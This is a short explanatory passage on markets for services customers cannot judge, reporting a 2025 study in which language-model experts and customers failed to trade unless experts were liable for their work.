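Neither complaints nor challenges help much if customers can't judge the work even after they receive it. A car owner, for example, may never find out whether a repair was necessary. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports experiments on such services in which customers and experts met only once. When language models played both sides, no trade succeeded unless the experts were liable for their work. The AI experts set their prices too high and did little to address customers' fears of fraud, so the AI customers refused to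 buy. This protected them from being cheated but did not get them an honest expert. Without liability, markets made up of people did considerably better than those made up of AI agents.
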